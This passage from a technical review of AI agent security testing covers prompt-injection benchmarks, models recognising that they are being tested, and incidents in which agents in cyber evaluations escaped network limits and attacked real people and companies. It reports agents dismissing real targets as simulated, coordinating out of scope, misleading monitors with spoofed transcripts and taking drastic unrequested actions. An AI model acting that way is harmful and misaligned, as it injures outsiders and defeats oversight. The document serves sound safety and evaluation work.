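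AgentDojo is probably mislabeled, though. *AgentDojo* (2024) has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), it simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and a Slack chat. The agent reads and changes the stored state through a fixed set of functions, and a program checks that state at the end. This fits the survey's own definition of a sandboxed benchmark. The survey's run of AgentDojo also left out its sandbox tasks. Both benchmarks therefore belong on the same level, and something other than containers must explain the gap.

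The AgentDojo figures look odd. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview all have an attack success rate of 100%, yet none obeyed any planted instructions on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues explain that capable models follow every instruction, including planted ones, and note that the models' rankings agree across AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. They calculated the attack success rate as one minus the benchmark's "security" score. If that score is already the share of attacks that succeed, the subtraction gives the share that fail, and the rankings would still agree across workplaces. This is only a conjecture, but the team has released its results, so others can check it.

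WASP is the only benchmark the survey classes as live. *ceLLMate* (2025), which describes a sandbox for browser agents, reuses two WASP tasks: commenting on a GitLab issue and upvoting one. GitLab is a code-sharing platform that anyone can install on their own server, so these tasks don't have to involve the public site. One of WASP's attacks tries to make the agent create an access token, and a tester would have good reason not to run it on real accounts. The "live" label may be right, but the tasks alone don't establish it. If AgentDojo and WASP both belong at lower levels, only three of the 40 benchmarks remain in the survey's top two.

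WASP's 86% also includes attacks that succeeded only in part. *ceLLMate* reports that its fixed attacks rarely succeed from start to finish, and replaces the agent with 12 scripts that carry out the attacker's goals directly. The scripts show whether the defences around an agent would stop it if it were fully hijacked. They also help separate the two problems in this section, because a script can't suspect that it is in a test. If a script can send a file out of the sandbox and the agent doesn't, the cause is the agent's behaviour.

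### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

One of the two main measures of evaluation awareness is verbalised evaluation awareness, the share of runs in which a model writes, unprompted, that it may be in a test. A second model usually reads the transcripts and counts these remarks. The count is a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. It also depends on how much of the model's reasoning the tester can read.

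To measure the realism win rate, the researchers show another copy of the tested model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and ask which looks more realistic. The rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the test. A rate of 50% means it can't tell them apart, and a rate near zero means it nearly always can. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, consider this measure closer to an upper bound on awareness of being tested, because comparing two complete transcripts on request is easier than noticing something strange in the middle of a task.

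Their paper describes two ways to make Petri, the emulated testing tool, more convincing. In the first, the tested model runs inside a real coding program (Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI). The system prompt, tool descriptions and program's reminders are genuine, but Petri's auditor model still controls everything else the tested model sees. In the second, the auditor drafts several versions of each move. A copy of the tested model criticises the drafts, the auditor revises them, and the copy picks the most realistic one.

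| Tested model | Coding tests: ordinary Petri | Coding tests: real coding program | Wider set of tests: ordinary Petri | Wider set of tests: revised moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% | 14% | 23% |

The real coding program more than doubled the win rate for Sonnet 4.6, but Opus 4.8 still identified the test in about 97% of pairs. Only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. The coding tests used just 12 scenarios and 12 rewordings of them. Verbalised awareness, which is how often the tested models mentioned their suspicions, stayed roughly the same.

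Many of these scenarios involved dramatic situations, such as a chance for the model to copy itself elsewhere, which a model could recognise as a test in any environment. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore also started tests from the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions, so that each pair contained a real and a re-created version of the same task. The best single method still won less than 20% of comparisons for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. For these two models, the emulated environment made the test recognisable even when the task was ordinary.

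### Does a more realistic test find more misbehaviour?

A model can recognise a test and still behave as usual, so a low win rate doesn't prove that the results are wrong. It is more useful to test whether behaviour changes when the test becomes more realistic. In the experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues, behaviour did change, but not always in the same direction.

With the revised moves, Petri's score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's score in ordinary Petri came from drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these actions when it had documents proving wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human. The realistic tests never combined all three conditions, and in them GPT-5.5 raised its concerns with the people it was working for instead.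 Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when the harm in a test was explicit, but was more likely to go along when the harm was part of routine work and built up gradually.

This suggests that an unrealistic test can raise a false alarm about one agent while missing a failure in another. But the comparison doesn't isolate realism, because the revised tests were also longer and less blunt, and some drifted from the intended scenario. For GPT-5.5, the score for sticking to the scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

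The paper also cites Gram, a similar tool that Google researchers use on Gemini agents. Measured sabotage fell close to zero when the researchers made the environments more realistic and reduced the nudges to misbehave. They changed both at once, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from realism. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that realistic tests find more failures.

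### A task can look like a test anywhere

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons an agent may suspect it is being tested. Environment-driven awareness comes from the surroundings, such as a tool that returns obviously invented output, while task-driven awareness comes from the request itself. For example, an agent given a convenient opportunity to sabotage safety research may suspect a test even if every file around it is genuine.

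To separate the effect of the environment from that of the task, the team collected real Claude Code sessions from its own staff and summarized the task in each. It then ran these tasks again in a version of Petri that closely imitated Claude Code, so the real and re-created sessions differed mainly in their environment. The team also ran a separate set of sabotage scenarios through the same imitation.

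On the ordinary tasks, most models did worse than guessing at telling the sessions apart, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, picked out the re-created session 62% of the time. But all the models could distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use, and they often mentioned that the situation was high-stakes and sensitive when explaining their answers. The more realistic environment had removed most of the awareness that came from the surroundings, but not the awareness that came from the task.

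These models are now several releases old. Later experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that newer models recognize re-created sessions more easily, although the two teams used different transcripts and different imitations of the coding program. Differences in writing style may also have helped or misled the models in the earlier comparison, because all the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas each model judged re-created sessions of its own.

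In the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of runs when it could reason first, compared with 17.1% for the pre-release Opus 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but Souly and colleagues couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning, so the model may still have suspected a test.

They argue that task-driven awareness may sometimes be unavoidable, since many of the worst risks arise only in tasks that people don't yet give to models. It also distorts a test less if the agent will face the same task in use. An agent that finds the task suspicious in a sandbox should also find it suspicious in use, so its cautious behaviour in the test would be representative. This argument fails if the real attack looks less like a test than the tester's version does.

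### Replaying real use

OpenAI's simulated deployments replay real ChatGPT conversations instead of using invented tasks. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's awareness in real use, in these simulations and in traditional tests. GPT-5.2 is also several releases old now.

| Measure | Real use | Traditional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | At least 98.9% |
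| The model writes that it may be in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% |
| The model reasons about how others oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 61.87–76.03% |

On all three measures, the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, so at most about 14% of the simulated conversations looked like tests to the other copy. Traditional tests were often recognizable from their format, such as a request for a file called "solution.py" or an exam-style question.

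The awareness comparison is a favourable case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had already taken part in. A new model would be continuing from another model's replies, and might notice. The conversations were also mostly chats, whereas an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on the state of files and services at a particular moment.

Williams and colleagues tried this harder case with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems would have risked the very harm they wanted to predict, so another model produced the tools' answers. They gave this simulator four kinds of help:

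- the original session, so that a repeated tool call could get the same answer
- a copy of the code from the right date, in a container where it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

Without this help, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost as often as it would have by guessing. This is a promising use of read-only access because the simulator can look up real information while the tested agent never touches the real service. The 49.5% may somewhat overstate the simulator's realism, because the researchers improved it over eight rounds against the same kind of judge. The original session also becomes less helpful to the simulator once the new agent takes a different path, as it would after obeying a planted instruction.

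### What an agent can find out inside a sandbox

A full sandbox runs real tools, so the agent can use them to investigate the sandbox. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put OpenClaw in a sandbox on their research platform and asked it to learn as much as it could about how and why it was there. At first, they blocked all network access except an internal connection to language models.

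The agent identified AISI, its cloud provider and the full name of the employee running the experiment. It also mapped part of AISI's systems and built a timeline of the institute's research. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information. It concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, partly from prior knowledge of the kind of work AISI does.

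The researchers had asked the agent to look for these clues, so the experiment shows what an agent can discover when it tries. It doesn't measure how often an agent would discover them during ordinary work. An agent fixing a failing test, for example, may never look. To find out, a tester could search the transcripts for moments when the agent examines its surroundings for no reason connected with the task.

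AISI warns that an empty environment can itself be a sign of testing, so removing everything that identifies the tester may not be enough. A developer's machine has half-finished projects, old downloads and years of command history, and a sandbox with one project and one credential looks staged by comparison. The ordinary clutter that a tester adds to expose an add-on's hidden behavior may therefore also make the agent less suspicious. The clutter has to be consistent, because a command history that refers to projects missing from the disk could also indicate a test.

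### When an agent mistakes real people for simulated ones

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat something real as simulated. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people while describing them as simulated "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model had good reason to think they were simulated.

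One experiment started from the summary that Mythos 5 had been working from shortly before an attack on the maintainer of a software project. Statements were added to the summary saying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the model was on the real internet. The model then either continued the task with simulated tool results or was asked about the maintainer. With about four added statements, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When it continued the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 added statements. A section that explicitly told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

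The model often had poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred from a settings file for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid reason that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that would have allowed the model to carry on, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". The model was in a simulation in these follow-up experiments, so its conclusion was partly right by accident. The reasoning was still poor, because it led to the same conclusion when the maintainer was real.

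The team then ran eight models through 100 invented cyber challenges, again with simulated tools. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 0% to 8%. Most models considered in most of their runs whether services such as GitHub were simulated, but all except Astra more often said the services were real. In 89% of runs, Astra said its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the others.

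Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish this simulation awareness from a model's suspicion that someone is testing its alignment (whether it keeps to its intended goals). A model that thinks nothing is real may attack more freely than it would in use, so the test overstates the risk, while a model that suspects an alignment test may behave unusually well, so the test understates it. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked far less, and the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

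The researchers advise against completely discounting results like Astra's 32%, where the model had identified its tools as fake, partly because some models also describe real use as a simulation. The attacks were also outside the scope of Astra's instructions, whether or not the targets existed.

### Suspicion on the real host

Running an agent on the real host removes many signs of an artificial environment, because the file history, service responses and command log are all real. But the task itself can still look like a test. If a project file contains an instruction to send a credential to an unknown address, the agent may recognise a standard security exercise on any machine. GPT-5.2 mistook even some real ChatGPT conversations for tests, often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

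The tester's precautions can also make the agent suspect a test. On a read-only host, writes fail and the network doesn't respond, which is unusual for a working laptop. With an overlay, a recording server that answers every request the same way may look odd. None of the studies above measured awareness on a read-only host, so it is unknown whether the real files lower suspicion more than the restrictions raise it.

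Suppose the developer's agent reads the planted instructions in a microVM, remarks that they look like a prompt-injection test, and ignores them. The tester can run the same project in the overlay on her laptop, with the same recording network, to see whether the microVM prompted the remark. If the agent makes the remark equally often in both places, the planted text is the more likely cause. She can then rewrite the instructions to resemble ordinary set-up notes and try again.

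Comparing the two settings takes many runs. If the agent leaks the credential in 30% of runs in one setting and 50% in the other, 50 runs in each are barely enough to distinguish the difference from chance, because the 95% confidence interval extends about 19 percentage points either side of the 20-point difference. A handful of runs in each would reveal only a very large effect.

The agent may also decide that the credential in the home folder is a dummy and send it because that seems harmless. This guess is correct in the microVM, but on the laptop it gives away a working key unless the recording server intercepts it. The tester should count both cases as leaks and note in the report that the agent took the credential for a dummy.

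## What damage can the test itself do?

A security test can harm the machine it runs on, the people who use that machine, and outsiders. The tester can usually get permission from the machine's owner and users, but outsiders haven't agreed to anything and may never learn that a test took place. In 2026 three organisations reported that agents in their own tests had attacked outsiders.

| Environment | Deletion | Disclosure | Contact with outsiders | What the tester can undo |
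|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated tools | None | Only what the tester wrote into the scenario | None | Nothing to undo |
| Full sandbox, closed network | Test files | Test data reaches the model's maker | None, unless the boundary fails | Everything, by deleting the sandbox |
| Full sandbox, open internet | Test files, and anything the agent can delete on remote services | Test data, and whatever the agent takes from others | Possible | Only what happened inside the sandbox |
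| Read-only host | None on the host if the tester has closed every way to write | Real secrets reach the model's maker, and others if the network allows | Depends on the network | Credentials can be replaced, but leaked data can't be recalled |
| Unrestricted host | Anything the agent's account can delete | Real secrets, to anyone | Possible | Files that have a backup |

The network setting affects the risk to outsiders in every row where real tools run. It also largely determines what the tester can undo, because a snapshot restores only the tester's own machine.

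### A small demonstration

*AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested two attacks on both an ordinary Linux machine and a sandbox that runs in its own virtual machine. One tried to delete every file on the system and read secrets from the host's environment variables. The other opened a web page that collected login tokens and sent them to an outside server.

On the ordinary machine, the deletion made the system permanently unstable, the secrets were exposed, and the tokens left the machine. In the sandbox, the deletion affected only the sandbox's files, the host's secrets weren't there, and a network rule blocked the connection to the outside server.

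The authors all work for Alibaba Cloud, which runs AgentBay as a service, so they had an interest in this result. They scripted the harmful commands, don't report how many times they ran them, and describe the evaluation in their list of contributions as "with hypothetical data". The damage to the ordinary machine is a little surprising, because the standard Linux delete command normally won't run on the top folder without an extra option, and an ordinary user account can't delete most system files.

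The comparison is still a useful illustration because a different protection stopped each attack. A separate file system contained the deletion, and a network rule stopped the theft. Read-only permission alone would have stopped the deletion but not the theft.

### Internet access granted on purpose

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tested seven models in 122 runs, inside virtual machines that separated the agents from the rest of its systems. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests.

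In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Most of these actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it considers several cases close calls because alert people, not a technical barrier, stopped the agent.

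The virtual machines worked as AISI had designed them to. No agent tried to break out of them or attack AISI's own systems. The agents reached outsiders through a connection that AISI had opened for them.

### Tests that were only supposed to be isolated

Anthropic began searching the records of its cyber tests after OpenAI disclosed an incident on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six of the 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. The incidents occurred in environments supplied by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The usual cyber filters were also off in these runs.

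The consequences were more serious than in AISI's case:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to enter more of that company's infrastructure.
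- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

In September, Anthropic added that Opus 4.7 had also deleted some of the company's records. Restoring the test environment does not recover those records, just as removing the malicious package did not repair the systems that had already run it.

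The September update also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a simple scan picked out and found no other case of similar or worse severity. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It now gives the models more of the blame, because they discounted good evidence that their targets were real.

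Testers could easily repeat the mistake of the matching company name. In the running example, an outside address that the tester invents without checking may belong to someone else. An address that the tester owns is safer.

### Agents that got past the boundary

OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well agents can exploit software flaws, and reduced the models' refusals for it. As OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure, it had restricted the network to let the agents install software packages through an internal service and do nothing else online. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face in search of the test's solutions.

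METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the incident with help from a contractor at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents meant to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

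OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Some of them copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, and gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

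*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, and found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets. Much of the damage was therefore repairable, though the work took up Hugging Face's staff time, and nobody can guarantee that copied data is private again.

### Would a read-only test machine have helped?

In all three cases, most of the harm happened on other people's systems. The test machines were disposable, so a read-only disk would have protected files that nobody needed. It might have slowed the agents down, since they wrote programs as they worked, but they could have written those programs in a scratch folder.

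Running the tests on a real host with read-only permission could have done more damage. The agents could have reached outsiders the same way, and they would also have found the host owner's real credentials.

Read-only access to *remote* services is more promising. AISI's agents needed to download tools, but not to create accounts or propose changes to other people's code. A network rule that permits only certain downloads would have blocked most of what they did. OpenAI's test had roughly this arrangement, but the arrangement failed because the service that handled the downloads had a flaw. The agents had also been saving messages for one another on that service. Stricter read-only permissions might have prevented the messages, but they wouldn't have fixed the flaw.

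The right fix therefore depends on the cause. AISI could have prevented its incident by withholding the open connection. Anthropic and Irregular had already decided to withhold it but needed to check that the test environment didn't have one. OpenAI needed a second barrier behind the package service, because checking the settings wouldn't have revealed a flaw that nobody knew about.

### Do these rates apply to ordinary agents?

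Agents acted out of scope in 8.2% of AISI's runs (10 of 122). Anthropic's original figure was six in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, mostly because they measure different things. Every AISI run had an open connection and used one of two cyber ranges, while Anthropic counted a large, varied set of runs in which a connection was possible.

Neither rate is a good estimate for a coding agent that fixes tests. The agents in these incidents had instructions to break into something, and the usual safeguards were off. Some of their tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks before the incident, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going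 beyond the intended scope. (Other agents went out of scope even though they had what they needed.)

The software around a model also affects how readily it compromises infrastructure. OpenAI later built a test that measures this while the model works on ExploitGym. The rate of compromise can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the software and system prompt used in ChatGPT.

The risk also depends on the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 acted out of scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and the other five models together in none of 44. In Anthropic's simulation of its own Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

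Anthropic, which sells the models, thinks this misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. AISI has no models to sell and also saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. An agent in ordinary use probably attacks outsiders much less often than one under test. But it may have access to more valuable things, such as its user's email and cloud account, so a rare failure could still do a lot of damage.

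### Estimating the expected damage

A rough estimate of the expected damage per run is

D = p × q × L

where p is the chance that the agent acts out of scope, q is the chance that the boundary fails when it does, and L is the average loss if the boundary fails.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent acts out of scope in 1% of runs. If nothing stops it, the average loss is $10,000 in deleted files, $20,000 in stolen data and $20,000 in harm to outsiders. Read-only permission eliminates the loss from deleted files, and a sandbox that contains only test data eliminates the losses from both deleted files and stolen data. A closed network fails 5% of the time.

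| Set-up | p | q | L | Expected damage per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted host, open network | 1% | 100% | $50,000 | $500 |
| Read-only host, open network | 1% | 100% | $40,000 | $400 |
| Sandbox, open network | 1% | 100% | $20,000 | $200 |
| Read-only host, closed network | 1% | 5% | $40,000 | $20 |
| Sandbox, closed network | 1% | 5% | $20,000 | $10 |

Here, closing the network reduces the expected damage by 95%, while making the host read-only reduces it by 20%. Read-only permission would matter much more with an agent that often deletes files by mistake but never contacts anyone. The table leaves out the secrets that reach the model's maker whenever the agent reads them on a real host.

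A thousand runs in the closed sandbox have an expected cost of $10,000, but the losses could come all at once. If the 5% is the chance that someone has misconfigured the network for the whole batch, the tester has a 95% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of about ten incidents costing $200,000 in total. In Anthropic's incidents, too, the same mistake affected several tests.

It is also easy to underestimate q, the chance that the boundary fails against an agent already acting out of scope. Such an agent may be unusually persistent, so a boundary that has held through thousands of ordinary runs may not hold against it.

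### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose a tester completes 300 runs without an incident. The true rate could still be above zero, and the highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is the p for which 300 clean runs would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.99%

If a test produces no incidents, the true incident rate is probably below about 3 divided by the number of runs. After 300 clean runs, the tester can say only that the rate is probably below about 1%, the rate that produced every loss in the table above. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and ruling out 1 in 23,500 takes about 70,000. The five models with no incidents in AISI's test had only 44 runs between them, so their true rate as a group could be as high as 6.6%.

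This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. AISI's runs weren't entirely independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. The calculation also assumes that the tester would notice an incident, but Anthropic's first search missed one. METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its own evaluations has found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is reassuring, but calculating a bound from it would require the number of runs and an estimate of how many incidents the scan would miss.

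### How long the incidents went unnoticed

| Organisation | First known activity | When it noticed | How it noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | General security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers |
| Anthropic | January | July and August | Searches of old transcripts |
| OpenAI | 26 May (internet access), 11 July (break-in at Hugging Face) | 19 July | A security alert about unusual use of credentials |

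None of the three had a monitor on these runs that could stop an agent in the act. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its alert, but the activity had already gone on for three days. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of US Representative Casar criticised the company for missing the April incident for roughly three months. The January incident, which came to light later, had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

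OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet, but the people who handled the later security response didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

### What the organisations changed

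AISI no longer gives agents open internet access by default in its cyber tests. Testers must now justify any access, and AISI is adding finer controls over which sites an agent can reach. AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. OpenAI is separating its sandboxes more strictly, so that a flaw in one service doesn't by itself open a route to the internet.

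Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. Anthropic now asks outside testers to close the network by default and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape from the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access, and to confirm that the task has a solution. This last check takes little work compared with the trouble that impossible tasks seem to have caused.

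Anthropic also wants prompts to state which targets and actions are in scope. It recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" over a statement such as "You do not have internet access". If the network is open by mistake, the statement is false and may lead the agent to treat real systems as simulated, while the instruction still applies. An agent won't always obey the instruction, though. In the experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 occasionally attacked despite an explicit ban.

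Both companies have expanded live monitoring. Anthropic's new monitor can block a tool call before it runs, end the task and alert a person. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all tool-using tests of its more capable models. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, although that estimate probably benefits from hindsight.

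When Anthropic tested its monitors on past incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor designed to review transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined in the OpenAI case were spoofed. A tester should therefore keep a separate network log that the agent can't edit.

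An alert helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI is setting clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule would have prevented a repeat of the decision on 27 June, if the alert had counted as severe. But agents can do a lot in 30 minutes. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from one weekend (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026), an average of about 180 every half hour. For an agent that can reach outsiders, it is safer to pause the run automatically and let a person decide whether to resume it.

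## What does each approach cost?

Few tests end in an incident, but every test requires the tester to build the environment, run the agent, check what the test flags, and restore the system. Published accounts often give only the cost of running the models, which can be the smallest part of the total.

### The cost of a confirmed finding

A test that flags many problems cheaply is a poor bargain if most of them turn out to be false. It is more useful to compare the cost of each finding that survives checking:

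C = (S + n × r + f × c) ÷ (f × v)

Here S is the set-up cost, n the number of runs, r the cost of one run, f the number of findings, c the cost of checking one finding, and v the share of findings that prove valid. r includes the cost of resetting the environment between runs, and S includes one-off repairs at the end, such as replacing exposed credentials. A tester who expects losses from incidents can add the expected damage per run to r.

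All the inputs below are illustrative. They assume that staff time costs £60 an hour and that checking a finding takes 20 minutes.

| | Emulator | Sandbox | Read-only host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the environment | £200 | £1,500 | £500 |
| Repairs at the end | £0 | £0 | £400 |
| 200 runs | £200 | £200 | £400 |
| Findings | 40 | 25 | 20 |
| Checking them at £20 each | £800 | £500 | £400 |
| Share that prove valid | 50% | 80% | 90% |
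| Confirmed findings | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Total cost | £1,200 | £2,200 | £1,700 |
| **Cost per confirmed finding** | **£60** | **£110** | **£94** |

The emulator wins with these inputs, but not by enough to survive every reasonable change to them:

| Change | Emulator | Sandbox | Read-only host |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £60 | £110 | £94 |
| Each run costs twice as much | £70 | £120 | £117 |
| Checking a finding costs £60 | £140 | £160 | £139 |
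| Only 25% of the emulator's findings are valid | £120 | £110 | £94 |
| Ten tests share the cost of building | £51 | £43 | £69 |

The share of valid findings has the largest effect. The emulator does worse than the read-only host when fewer than about 32% of its findings are valid, and worse than the sandbox when fewer than about 27% are. ToolEmu's 68.8% is well above both thresholds, but a test of a safer agent could fall below them.

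Most of the sandbox's cost is in building it, so reuse favours the sandbox. A company that tests every new version of its agent may therefore find the sandbox cheapest, even with the expense of keeping it up to date. The read-only host gains less from reuse because each test may expose credentials that someone has to replace. Doubling the cost of a run doesn't change the ranking by cost.

### Building the environment

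An emulator should be much quicker to set up than a real sandbox. A secondhand figure for ToolEmu is about 15 minutes, against about 8 hours for a real sandbox, but neither the figure nor what Ruan's team timed has been verified. If the eight hours were spent once on building a sandbox, they would add £2.40 to each of 200 runs. If every test case took eight hours, a large test would be unaffordable. ToolEmu also dates from 2023, before UK AISI's sandboxing toolkit and Docker's sandboxes for coding agents, so a tester today would learn more from timing a few cases than from that ratio.

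Current tools create the container automatically, but someone still has to decide what goes in it. Even the software packages are hard to list in advance. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,833 recorded sessions in which agents wrote and ran code. In 30.8% of them, the agent imported a new package after its first step. The tester can install a large collection of common packages, or allow downloads and accept the extra network risk.

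Stronger isolation can also add unplanned debugging work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model's developers first ran all their task environments in gVisor, the substitute kernel. As they added more complicated tasks, a growing number needed Linux features that gVisor didn't support or handled slightly differently. They moved those tasks to Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines. A security tester with the same problem might first spend hours working out whether the agent or the sandbox caused a failure.

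A read-only host needs no copied files, but the tester has to find and block every way of making a change. Some of this work can be fairly light on Linux. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that confines individual commands on the host without administrator rights or a container image. It can limit which files a command reads, where it writes and which computers it contacts, and can discard file changes afterwards, as an overlay does. The tool needs Linux kernel 6.12 or later, so it wouldn't help on a developer's Mac.

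### Running the agent

Isolation makes each run a little slower. In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) measured how long a complete container took to start on one server, with the container image (the packaged files it starts from) already downloaded. They also tested processor performance by counting how many rounds of a prime-number calculation each system finished per second.

| System | Boundary | Start-up time | Processor test, rounds per second |
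|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | Container | 0.57 s | 368 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 0.68 s | 367 |
| Kata Containers | Small virtual machine | 1.9 s | 367 |
| Firecracker | Small virtual machine | 2.4 s | 184 |

Moore and Zenla sell a competing product, so they had an interest in showing the others' weaknesses. They think Firecracker scored low on the processor test because it made poor use of the four processors they had assigned to it. Its start-up time also includes more than booting the virtual machine, while its makers usually quote only the boot time.

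If the tester creates one sandbox per run, these start-up times hardly matter. Over 200 runs, Firecracker would add about six minutes compared with Docker. They matter more if the tester starts a fresh sandbox for every command, because a coding agent may issue dozens of commands a minute. Wang and Zheng's tool adds about 5 milliseconds to a command. Starting the same command in Docker took about 44 times as long overall, though that is still only around a quarter of a second.

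The tester's equipment can affect start-up time as much as the type of sandbox does. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) measured a start-up time of 568 milliseconds on a solid-state disk and 1,157 on a hard disk. Docker took 2.69 times as long to start on a Mac as on native Linux. Start-up times for images between 5 MB and 155 MB differed by only 2.5%.

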